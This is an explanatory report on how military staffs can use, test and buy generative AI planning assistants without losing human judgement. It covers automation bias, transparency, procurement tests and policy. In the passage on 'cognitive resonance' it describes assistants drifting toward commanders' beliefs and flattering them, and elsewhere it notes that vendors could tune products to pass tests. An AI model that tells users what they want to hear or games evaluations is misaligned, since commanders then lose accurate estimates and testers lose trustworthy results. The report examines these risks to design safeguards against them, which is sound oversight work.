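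In a third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. Officers already have far stronger reasons to get a plan right, but they rarely find out so quickly whether they did. Exercises could give them that feedback.

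People also report thinking critically less often when they are confident in the AI's ability to do a task, and more often when they are confident in their own. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), published by Microsoft, found this pattern in a survey of 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. They gave 936 examples of this use and said they had thought critically in 59 percent of them. The survey relies on self-reports, and people may trust AI most with tasks that need little thought.

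### Why a better assistant can produce worse plans

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that the most reliable systems can be the most dangerous, because people stop watching a machine that is nearly always right. Some experimental evidence supports this. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

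Some invented figures show when the claim would hold:

| Share of the assistant's plans that are flawed | Share of flaws the staff catches | Flawed plans that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 80 percent | 2 in 100 |
| 4 percent | 10 percent | 3.6 in 100 |
| 1 percent | None | 1 in 100 |

Cutting the assistant's error rate from 10 to 4 percent makes the results worse because the staff has relaxed. Cutting it to 1 percent improves them, even though nobody is checking. The most dangerous assistant is reliable enough that people stop checking its work but still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

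Zerilli and colleagues accept this. With some exceptions, they would allow algorithmic tools in high-stakes decisions only if the tools are significantly better than people at the task. An army could show that a tool meets this standard for march times, but hardly for campaign plans.

People may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. The doctors found potentially precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the aid was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they examined without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign anyone at random, so other changes at the centres may account for some of the drop. Spotting growths is also very different from planning, so any loss of skill among planners would probably be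 a different size.

In their Modern War Institute essay, Barry and Wilcox quote a warning that officers who hand their thinking to machines will lose routine practice in judgement and end up "atrophied and unprepared". They offer no measurements of planners to support this prediction. But staffs would be unwise to wait for proof, since an occasional planning session without the assistant takes little extra effort. The session should include some arithmetic, because a convoy leader who has lost the connection at a broken bridge may have to work out by hand whether the fuel will last for the detour.

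### The case for handing work over

An officer who spends an hour calculating fuel needs has an hour less to consider why the enemy left a bridge standing. Pfaff describes AI as redistributing the cognitive load, so that people move from assembling the picture to interpreting it, judging risks and deciding what to do. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that, in one targeting case, 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system to match a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in Iraq. This comparison measures the labour saved but not the quality of the judgement.

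Shaw and Nave distinguish off-loading from what they call cognitive surrender. Someone who off-loads gives a tool part of the work and keeps reasoning about the rest, while someone who surrenders adopts the tool's answer without evaluating it. The officer off-loads if she has the assistant calculate both journey times and then decides herself whether the risk of being late is acceptable. She surrenders if she copies its route into the order without evaluating it.

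Handing over routine work can give officers more time to think, but it may not. The brigade at Fort Polk gained that time by having the tool write up a plan its officers had already worked out. Another headquarters that saved two hours on every order might issue twice as many orders, or lose half its staff. If the tool takes all the easy jobs, officers are also left with one difficult judgement after another, and six hours of that could tire them more than a day of mixed work. A commander who wants the saved time to improve judgement will have to keep some of it free of other work.

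### Does openness add to the load?

An assistant that shows uncertainty and sources gives the officer more to read, which may increase her workload. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) summarizes earlier research showing that coarse information often slows decisions and harms awareness and performance, while detailed information typically raises cognitive load.

Researchers have tested this mostly with people who manage several unmanned vehicles. Many of the experiments use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It divides the information an agent (software that plans or acts on a person's behalf) can show into three levels. At the first level, the agent shows its goals and proposed actions. The second level adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

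Joseph Mercado and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions, and an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each. In three out of eight missions, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. A planning assistant could fail in the same way if nobody told it that the convoy was carrying blood.

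Participants made better decisions the more the agent revealed. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two studies, also found that transparency improved accuracy. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016), performance rose when the display showed uncertainty, but people seemed to find that display less usable. A buyer who chose a display by asking users which they preferred might therefore pick one that they perform worse with.

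More information does not always improve accuracy. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a three-vehicle convoy and decided whether to accept an agent's detours. When they had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept bad detours. When they also saw the age of the agent's information, without guidance on what it implied, they became complacent again. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the agent's reasons made little difference. An officer may benefit more from seeing evidence about both routes than from a longer justification of one.

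Mercado and colleagues found that people took no longer to respond when the agent showed them more information, but in the 2025 hospital study, users took longer over a diagnosis when the AI system displayed low confidence. These results are compatible because a reason can help someone choose between two finished plans, while a warning of doubt gives them cause to look again.

The workload results are also mostly reassuring. In Mercado's experiment, neither the questionnaire nor the objective measures showed any increase in workload. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) concluded from the questionnaires in two studies that the benefits of transparency need not increase workload. The main contrary evidence is the physiological data from the convoy experiment and the high workload scores in the drone study when several events and explanations arrived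 together.

In a systematic review of 17 experiments, first published in 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload when people were responding to an agent's proposals or supervising it. Results varied with the task and the display. According to a 2025 review by Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti, cited in the West Point study, the best protection against automation bias is a design that prompts people to verify the output themselves. The West Point researchers add that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

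So openness and a manageable workload are compatible, at least when the amount of added information is small. In most of these experiments one person made a series of short decisions with a few extra lines or symbols on the screen. A convoy plan might draw on forty documents, and an assistant that displayed all of them at once could easily overload the officer.

### A layered display for the convoy

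One solution is to show very little at first and let the officer open the rest. For the convoy, the first view could have three lines:

| Line | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| The choice | North: 8.5 hours on average, with a 25 percent chance of missing the 12-hour deadline. South: 10 hours, in time. |
| What would sink the northern route | The bridge is unusable. Chance that it is usable today: 75 percent (likely). |
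| Weakest source | Last inspection 7 days ago. About one bridge in ten here fails each week. |

The first line includes both routes so that the officer doesn't start from a single recommendation. The last line gives the failure rate and the date, because Wright's participants did worse when they saw an age they couldn't interpret. The weakest source is the one most likely to be wrong about something that would change the choice, and it may not be the oldest.

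The officer could open these lines to see the distances and speeds, the evidence against each route, the road reports with their grades and shared origins, and the list of files that the assistant failed to read. The assistant should group these details under a few headings. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) studies how to group details so that an explanation stays informative without becoming too complex.

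Software could also adjust how much it shows. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) studies systems that vary their transparency to suit the user's trust and workload. That might help an overloaded officer, but she would no longer know whether a short display meant there was little to report or that the software had left out details because of her workload. It would be safer to keep the first view fixed and let her control how much more she sees.

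Many officers will never open the other layers, just as probability ranges behind a link did little to help readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. Anything that could reverse the officer's choice should therefore appear in the first view. For example, if this morning's engineer report wouldn't open, the officer should see that without clicking.

The short view can also make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose the northern route depends on four more assumptions, such as fuel being available at a halfway depot, and each is 90 percent likely to hold, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49 percent. If any failure would make the convoy late, the chance of missing the deadline is 51 percent, about twice the figure in the first line. The assistant should calculate that figure from all five assumptions and state in the second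 line that there are four more.

A recent date may also reassure the officer too much. It shows when someone last looked at the bridge, but that observer may have misjudged its strength or seen a decoy.

The hardest problem to fix is that the assistant chooses which assumption to display. If it displays the assumption that a bridge is intact, but the real danger is an ambush in the hills beyond, the officer may send her only drone to inspect a sound bridge. Before she opens the display, she could write down what she thinks is most likely to make the plan fail. If the display shows something else, she has both to look into.

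## Testing and buying systems against these requirements

A buyer can test whether an assistant would lead an officer to send the drone to the wrong place. In an exercise, the controllers leave the bridge intact, put an ambush in the hills beyond it, and include a hint of the ambush in the reports. They then watch which assumption the assistant displays and where the officer sends the drone. The controllers know the right answer because they wrote the scenario, while a staff at war may never learn it.

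Wilcox and Pfaff worded their three requirements as aims, which almost any vendor can claim to meet. A buyer needs requirements specific enough that a product could fail to meet them.

### Statements that a test can fail

The thresholds in this table are illustrative. A real buyer would set them according to what a mistake would cost.

| Requirement | Statement | Method | Illustrative threshold |
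|---|---|---|---|
| Accept uncertainty | Claims that the assistant rates 90 percent likely are right about 90 percent of the time | Check 200 such claims about bridges, fuel and march times | 85 to 95 percent are right |
| Be open about sources | Each factual line in the plan leads to a dated source that supports it | An auditor opens the sources for 100 lines | 95 lines pass, including every line that could change the route |
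| Be open about sources | The assistant reports any file it could not read | Lock one file in each of 20 planning runs | The first view reports all 20 |
| Manage cognitive load | Staffs still notice errors when they are rushed or bored | Plant an error during a rush, or after 20 sound drafts | 8 staffs in 10 find it before the order goes out |
| Support ownership | The staff can repair the plan without the assistant | Switch the assistant off and announce that the bridge is down | 8 staffs in 10 produce a workable new plan within 20 minutes |

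The number of trials matters as much as the threshold. If the 200 claims in the first test are independent, a perfectly calibrated assistant would pass more than 98 percent of the time, while one that was right only 75 percent of the time would almost never pass. With 40 claims, the calibrated assistant would fail nearly one time in five.

Twenty locked files are too few. An assistant that overlooked one locked file in ten would still report all 20 about 12 percent of the time. Since software can run this test overnight, the buyer could do 300 runs, and a perfect score would then nearly rule out a miss rate above 1 percent. The last two tests need people, so they will always have fewer trials.

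A vendor could pass some of these tests without helping planners. Its assistant could pad the plan with well-cited but trivial facts, or help staffs find the planted error by flagging every line. The buyer should choose which lines to audit and count false alarms. If the assistant raises 30 warnings to catch one error and each takes two minutes to check, an officer will spend an hour checking them.

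The thresholds for people also need a comparison with staffs working without the assistant. If staffs find six in ten planted errors without an assistant and seven in ten with one, the assistant has helped, even though the staffs using it missed the target of eight. A buyer who knew only the result with the assistant might reject a useful product.

Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, suggested using intensive simulation to judge how well operators use AI tools and whether their interventions are necessary, according to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). Kendall was talking about combat, where he would let AI decide whom to kill once it did so better than people. The method also suits planning. Each time an officer overrides the assistant, the controllers can simulate both versions of the plan and record which did better. An officer who overrides it 20 times and improves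 the plan twice probably doesn't have better judgement than one who overrides it three times and improves the plan each time.

Official results have mostly measured how much a system produces, which doesn't show whether it would pass any of the tests in the table. For example, ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (2026) highlights the thousands of solutions from the Air Force's trials.

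### Pfaff's measures of fit

Pfaff proposes broader measures of how well the whole arrangement of people, machines and data fits the environment it has to work in. Representational fit concerns how the system presents the situation, inferential fit concerns the explanations it helps people form, and adaptive fit concerns the resulting decisions and how they improve with feedback.

| Fit | Measure | What it assesses | How a tester could score it now |
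|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Fidelity | Whether the picture is accurate, current and detailed enough | Compare the display with the true state of the exercise |
| Representational | Efficiency and survivability | Demands on power and bandwidth, and signals an enemy could detect | Measure them with instruments |
| Representational | Scalability and flexibility | Ability to take in new data and move between data layers | Time how long it takes to add a new source |
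| Representational | Anomaly and trend detection | Whether the system flags unusual patterns | Count hits, misses and false alarms |
| Representational | Uncertainty representation | Whether it conveys the limits of its knowledge | Check calibration, and judge whether the display prompts useful questions |
| Representational | Intelligibility | Whether people understand the situation better | Quiz the staff, and judge their explanations |
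| Inferential | Plausibility | How well a hypothesis accounts for the evidence | Human judgement |
| Inferential | Coherence | Whether it is consistent with itself and with existing knowledge | Count contradictions, and judge how serious they are |
| Inferential | Contextual fit | Whether it picks out the right variables and how they interact | Human judgement |
| Inferential | Action-guiding value | Whether it reduces uncertainty enough to act | Human judgement, which depends on the risk the commander accepts |
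| Adaptive | Output quality | Whether the system leads to good decisions | Exercise results, and judges' scores |
| Adaptive | Feedback responsiveness | Whether it learns from new information and outcomes | Insert a report and see whether the estimate changes sensibly |
| Adaptive | Reassessment capacity | Whether it considers new options, goals and side effects | Count new options, and judge their value |

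For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are real anomalies) with recall (the share of real anomalies that the system flags). Suppose the controllers plant 20 anomalies and the system flags 30 items, of which 15 are real. Precision is 50 percent and recall is 75 percent. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.6.

A tester could therefore start on most of the representational measures now. The inferential measures are the hardest to score, although they are closest to what makes a campaign plan good or bad. Several people should score each hypothesis separately, without knowing whether it came from the machine. If one gives a hypothesis eight out of ten and another gives it three, the scores depend more on the judge than on the assistant.

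To assess output quality, Pfaff uses eight criteria from Douglas Peters and colleagues, including whether a decision was timely, complete and consistent with the facts. In an exercise, the controllers can check the facts immediately. Another criterion is the decision-maker's confidence. The buyer should leave it out of any total score because confidence was an unreliable guide to performance in the nurse scheduling study.

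Pfaff also argues that a system needs only a better fit than its competitors, not a perfect one. If so, the buyer should test it against an opposing team with a good assistant of its own. A system that does well against a scripted enemy might do badly against people who have learned which routes it tends to recommend.

### Could a system score well by agreeing?

Pfaff also wants future evaluations to measure "cognitive resonance", a term he takes from Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz. They define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, on a conceptual scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment).

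By that definition, an assistant that tells commanders what they want to hear would score very well. Suppose the commander expects the bridge to be usable and prefers the northern route. An assistant that always recommends north gets a score of 1, even if the bridge is down, and one that warns the commander that the bridge is down gets a lower score. Language models already tend to shift their confidence towards what the user believes, and training a model to raise its resonance score could make this worse.

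Pfaff intends resonance to enable people to understand, trust and act effectively on the system's hypotheses, and he warns that trust based on users' experience can reinforce their biases. But a vendor would optimise for agreement, because that is how the score is defined.

Another part of Pfaff's monograph suggests a remedy. He uses the philosopher John Searle's distinction between beliefs, which should fit the world, and desires, which people try to change the world to satisfy. The commander's expectation that the bridge is usable is a belief, while wanting the convoy to arrive early is a desire. An assistant should follow the commander's desires but be free to contradict the beliefs.

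A tester can check whether the commander's opinion sways the assistant's estimates and whether the assistant's recommendations take account of the stakes. The tester gives the assistant the same reports twice, once with a note that the commander thinks the bridge is usable and once with a note that the commander thinks it is down. The assistant's estimate of the probability that the bridge is usable should change by no more than, say, two percentage points. The tester then changes the cargo from spare tents to blood that a hospital needs within 12 hours. The recommended route should now change if the bridge is in doubt.

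### What a wargame reveals

Wargames are good at exposing failures nobody thought to test for. Before the War College's games, a buyer might not have thought to check whether Donovan calculated movement times or guessed them, or whether a player would defend a flawed plan because it came from a machine.

Wargames are poor at showing how often such failures happen. If a fault affects one plan in ten, a game that produces five plans has only a 41 percent chance of revealing it. If the fault does appear once, the organisers can't tell whether it affects one plan in twenty or one in two.

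A controlled comparison would use many short exercises instead of one long game. The organisers could randomly assign teams to three groups. One group makes its own convoy plan, another starts from a draft labelled as a colleague's work, and the third starts from the same draft labelled as an AI assistant's. The draft sends the convoy through a depot that holds too little fuel. Judges then score the plans without knowing which group each came from, and every team repairs its plan by hand after a bridge fails.

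Comparing the two groups with drafts would show whether officers defer more to a machine than to a colleague, which the War College's single team could not show. Comparing both with the first group would show whether starting from a flawed draft is worse than starting from nothing. Adding a group with a sound draft would also help, because an assistant that is usually right may be worth using even if some of its drafts are flawed.

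Suppose 80 percent of teams find the fuel problem in a colleague's draft and 50 percent find it in the assistant's. The organisers would need about 40 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With three groups and three officers per team, that is 360 officers. This would be impractical for a week-long wargame, but a large staff college could run a two-hour exercise over several classes. It could also have each team plan several convoys under different conditions, shuffling the order so that practice doesn't favour any one condition.

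The War College had planned a further game for spring 2026. Wilcox and Pfaff wrote that it would help the newly established Western Hemisphere Command prepare to defend the homeland, and would establish the standards for evaluating generative AI systems. A single game can suggest good standards, but it would take a comparison to show that systems meeting them lead to better plans.

### A British evaluation with former planners

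Before paying for a large experiment, a developer needs some idea of whether a tool is worth testing. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, describes an early evaluation for this purpose, done for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The project produced 65 ideas for new ways of planning at the operational level, where headquarters turn strategic aims into campaigns, and the team narrowed these to eight. The paper covers tests of two prototypes in early 2024.

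Two former operational-level planners used the prototypes to plan Operation Husky, the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. The first prototype identified people and organisations with a stake in an issue and described how each might see it. The idea comes from a diagram in which a farmer sees a pig as income, a vet sees a patient and a child sees a pet. The tool took 10 to 15 minutes to answer, and the planners kept working while they waited.

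The system named stakeholders its users had not considered, and its display prompted users to discuss how each stakeholder might react. It also saved them from searching the documents themselves.

The second prototype proposed "decisive conditions", the changes a campaign needs to bring about on the way to its goal. It was supposed to start from an analysis of the vulnerabilities central to the problem, but there was too little data on these, so it worked backwards from the goal. The planners found some of its proposals irrelevant or weak, and had to spend extra time making sense of the results. However, they found some of the new ideas useful and debated their own ideas more.

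Turner and colleagues suggest that planners trusted the first tool more because it did an analyst's job, while the second did the planners' own job. This is plausible, but the second tool's proposals also had more flaws.

Turner and colleagues conclude that the planners and the tools were more effective together than either would have been alone. The evaluation can't establish this because it had no comparison group of planners working without the tools. The two planners belonged to the research team and had led an earlier week of planning for the same operation, and that week supplied some of the tools' data. Researchers also stood in for unfinished parts of the software. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the planners' involvement and the stand-ins, and they expected the evidence to be weak at this stage. Another problem is that a language model's training data probably included public accounts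 of how the invasion turned out.

They also argue that accuracy is generally a poor measure for this kind of planning, because complex problems have no correct plan. They would judge tools by whether they stimulate useful thought. That makes sense for ideas, but it doesn't excuse errors in the facts behind them, since a fact such as whether a supposed stakeholder existed in Sicily in 1943 has a correct answer.

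They suggest that later tests use a new scenario, participants who haven't seen it, different levels of expertise, time pressure and sparse data. They also want to look for ways the tools make planning worse, which their first evaluation was not designed to find.

### Who can fix a failure

When an assistant fails a test, the fault may lie in the general model, the application built around it, the data system that feeds it, or the unit's own procedures. A vendor usually controls only some of these.

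| Layer | What it can contribute | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| General model | Give calibrated confidence and admit ignorance | Recover a date that the database has lost |
| Application | Call a calculator, log files and choose what appears first | Make an officer read the screen |
| Data system | Keep dates, origins and source grades | Decide how much risk is acceptable |
| Unit procedures | Have officers plan before they look, and practise without the tool | Improve the model's calibration |

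Testers can locate a fault by changing one layer at a time. Suppose the assistant calls the bridge usable based on a three-week-old image. The tester adds the image's date to the request and asks again. If the assistant now warns that the image is old, the fault is probably in the data system or the application, which never passed on the date. If it still gives no warning, the model or its instructions need work. If a warning appeared the first time and nobody read it, the unit should review its procedures and the display.

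Balis and O'Neill (2022) make a similar division in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They argue that commanders need to trust an AI system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, as well as the organisation around it. They consider the organisation the most difficult part and arguably the most critical. This is a problem for buyers because a contract with a vendor cannot supply that part.

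Developers publish documents describing how their general models should behave. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. These aims fit well with human ownership of plans.

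However, these documents describe aims that a model can fall short of. Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A military buyer therefore can't assume a version on a classified network follows the public document. The buyer should ask the developer to state any differences in writing, then run the calibration test on the version its staffs will use.

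### A licence that paid for use but not for repairs

Wilcox and Pfaff report that the War College found faults in Donovan but the government could not pay to have them fixed. GIDE, a Pentagon experimentation programme, funded the licences for Donovan and other vendors' products but did not allow the government to fund further development, and Donovan's performance did not improve. The War College had the kind of valid feedback from operational users that vendors at a Pentagon conference in September 2025 complained was hard to get.

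Its wargaming centre has been looking for other funding, including cooperative research agreements, a federal programme for small businesses and existing Army contracts. Wilcox and Pfaff add that buyers have to know what they need, and that if they want movement tables, they must ask for an assistant that performs the calculations.

They also blame commercial incentives. Developers build for the widest market to control costs, so the military gets the same models that high school students use for school reports. The complaint is fair for specialised needs such as source grades, but other customers also want correct arithmetic, and general models can now call calculators without the Army having paid for it. A buyer may get more from the right to swap in a better model than from paying to repair an old one, and can save its repair money for features nobody else wants.

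The contract could let the buyer keep its own test scenarios secret from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the product to them. The buyer would rerun them whenever the vendor changed the model or its instructions, and could return to the previous version if the new one failed. A fixed annual price would cover repairs, since a vendor who charges for each one has less reason to prevent faults. The vendor would then have a reason to deny faults, but agreed tests would settle many of those disputes. The buyer should also own the logs and keep them in a format that another vendor's product can read.

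A headquarters may have to change models for reasons unrelated to planning. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected in 2026 to the use of its technology for mass surveillance of US citizens and for autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court. A staff that loses its model this way also loses its record of how far it could trust that model's estimates, and would have to build a new record for the replacement.

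### What official rules require

Pentagon guidance dated 20 October 2026 gives buyers some of the leverage that the War College lacked. The guidance carries out an executive order against "woke AI", but one of its two principles requires language models to put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors must respond within 15 business days to a written notice that a model's output appears to break these principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Buyers can also ask for documents on a model's training, evaluations and safeguards.

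A response need not include a repair, and one that arrives within three weeks won't help a convoy that leaves tonight. Still, the department intends these provisions to be material terms of the contract, so it can act against a vendor who refuses to correct a violation.

The guidance may not apply to the systems that matter most for planning. The White House memo behind it does not cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Systems for commanding forces are generally national security systems. The memo's disclosure rules would be useful for them because a vendor that builds on someone else's model may have to reveal the instructions, extra training and filters it has added.

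Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known US rule on human judgement, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it concerns autonomy in weapon systems, so it doesn't cover an assistant that plans a supply convoy. The quoted phrase has also lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

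British and NATO principles cover military AI more broadly than the US weapons directive does, and they come closer to the three requirements. Britain's 2022 policy requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and a 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how defence organisations should apply it. The principles NATO's members agreed in 2021 call for clear human responsibility, AI that people can understand and trace through its sources and procedures, and testing throughout a system's life. But like the US directive, the British and NATO principles rely on the word "appropriate" and set no threshold that a planning assistant must meet.

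In November 2026, according to the US Treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a plan ten minutes after coming on shift is involved in the decision, so both countries could fully comply without anyone taking real responsibility for the plan.

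The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying future ones, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. That framework would be a good place for tests of calibration and tests that use planted errors.

For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed requiring AI and autonomous weapon systems to allow human supervision and intervention, keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and pass tests in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon office that would check compliance faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version, as introduced, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and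 a framework for getting models into use faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*.

Reports of near misses would be especially valuable for planning if the final law covers planning tools. When an officer catches an error before the order goes out, such as a wrong claim about a bridge, other staffs could learn from the report which errors to expect, and testers could learn which errors to plant in tests.

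Other proposals are further from becoming law. Senator Adam Schiff's bill on AI in weapons would require a new review whenever a system's AI capabilities change significantly. The same rule would suit planning assistants. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In early December, congressional leaders were about to release the final defence bill for 2027, which both houses still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).
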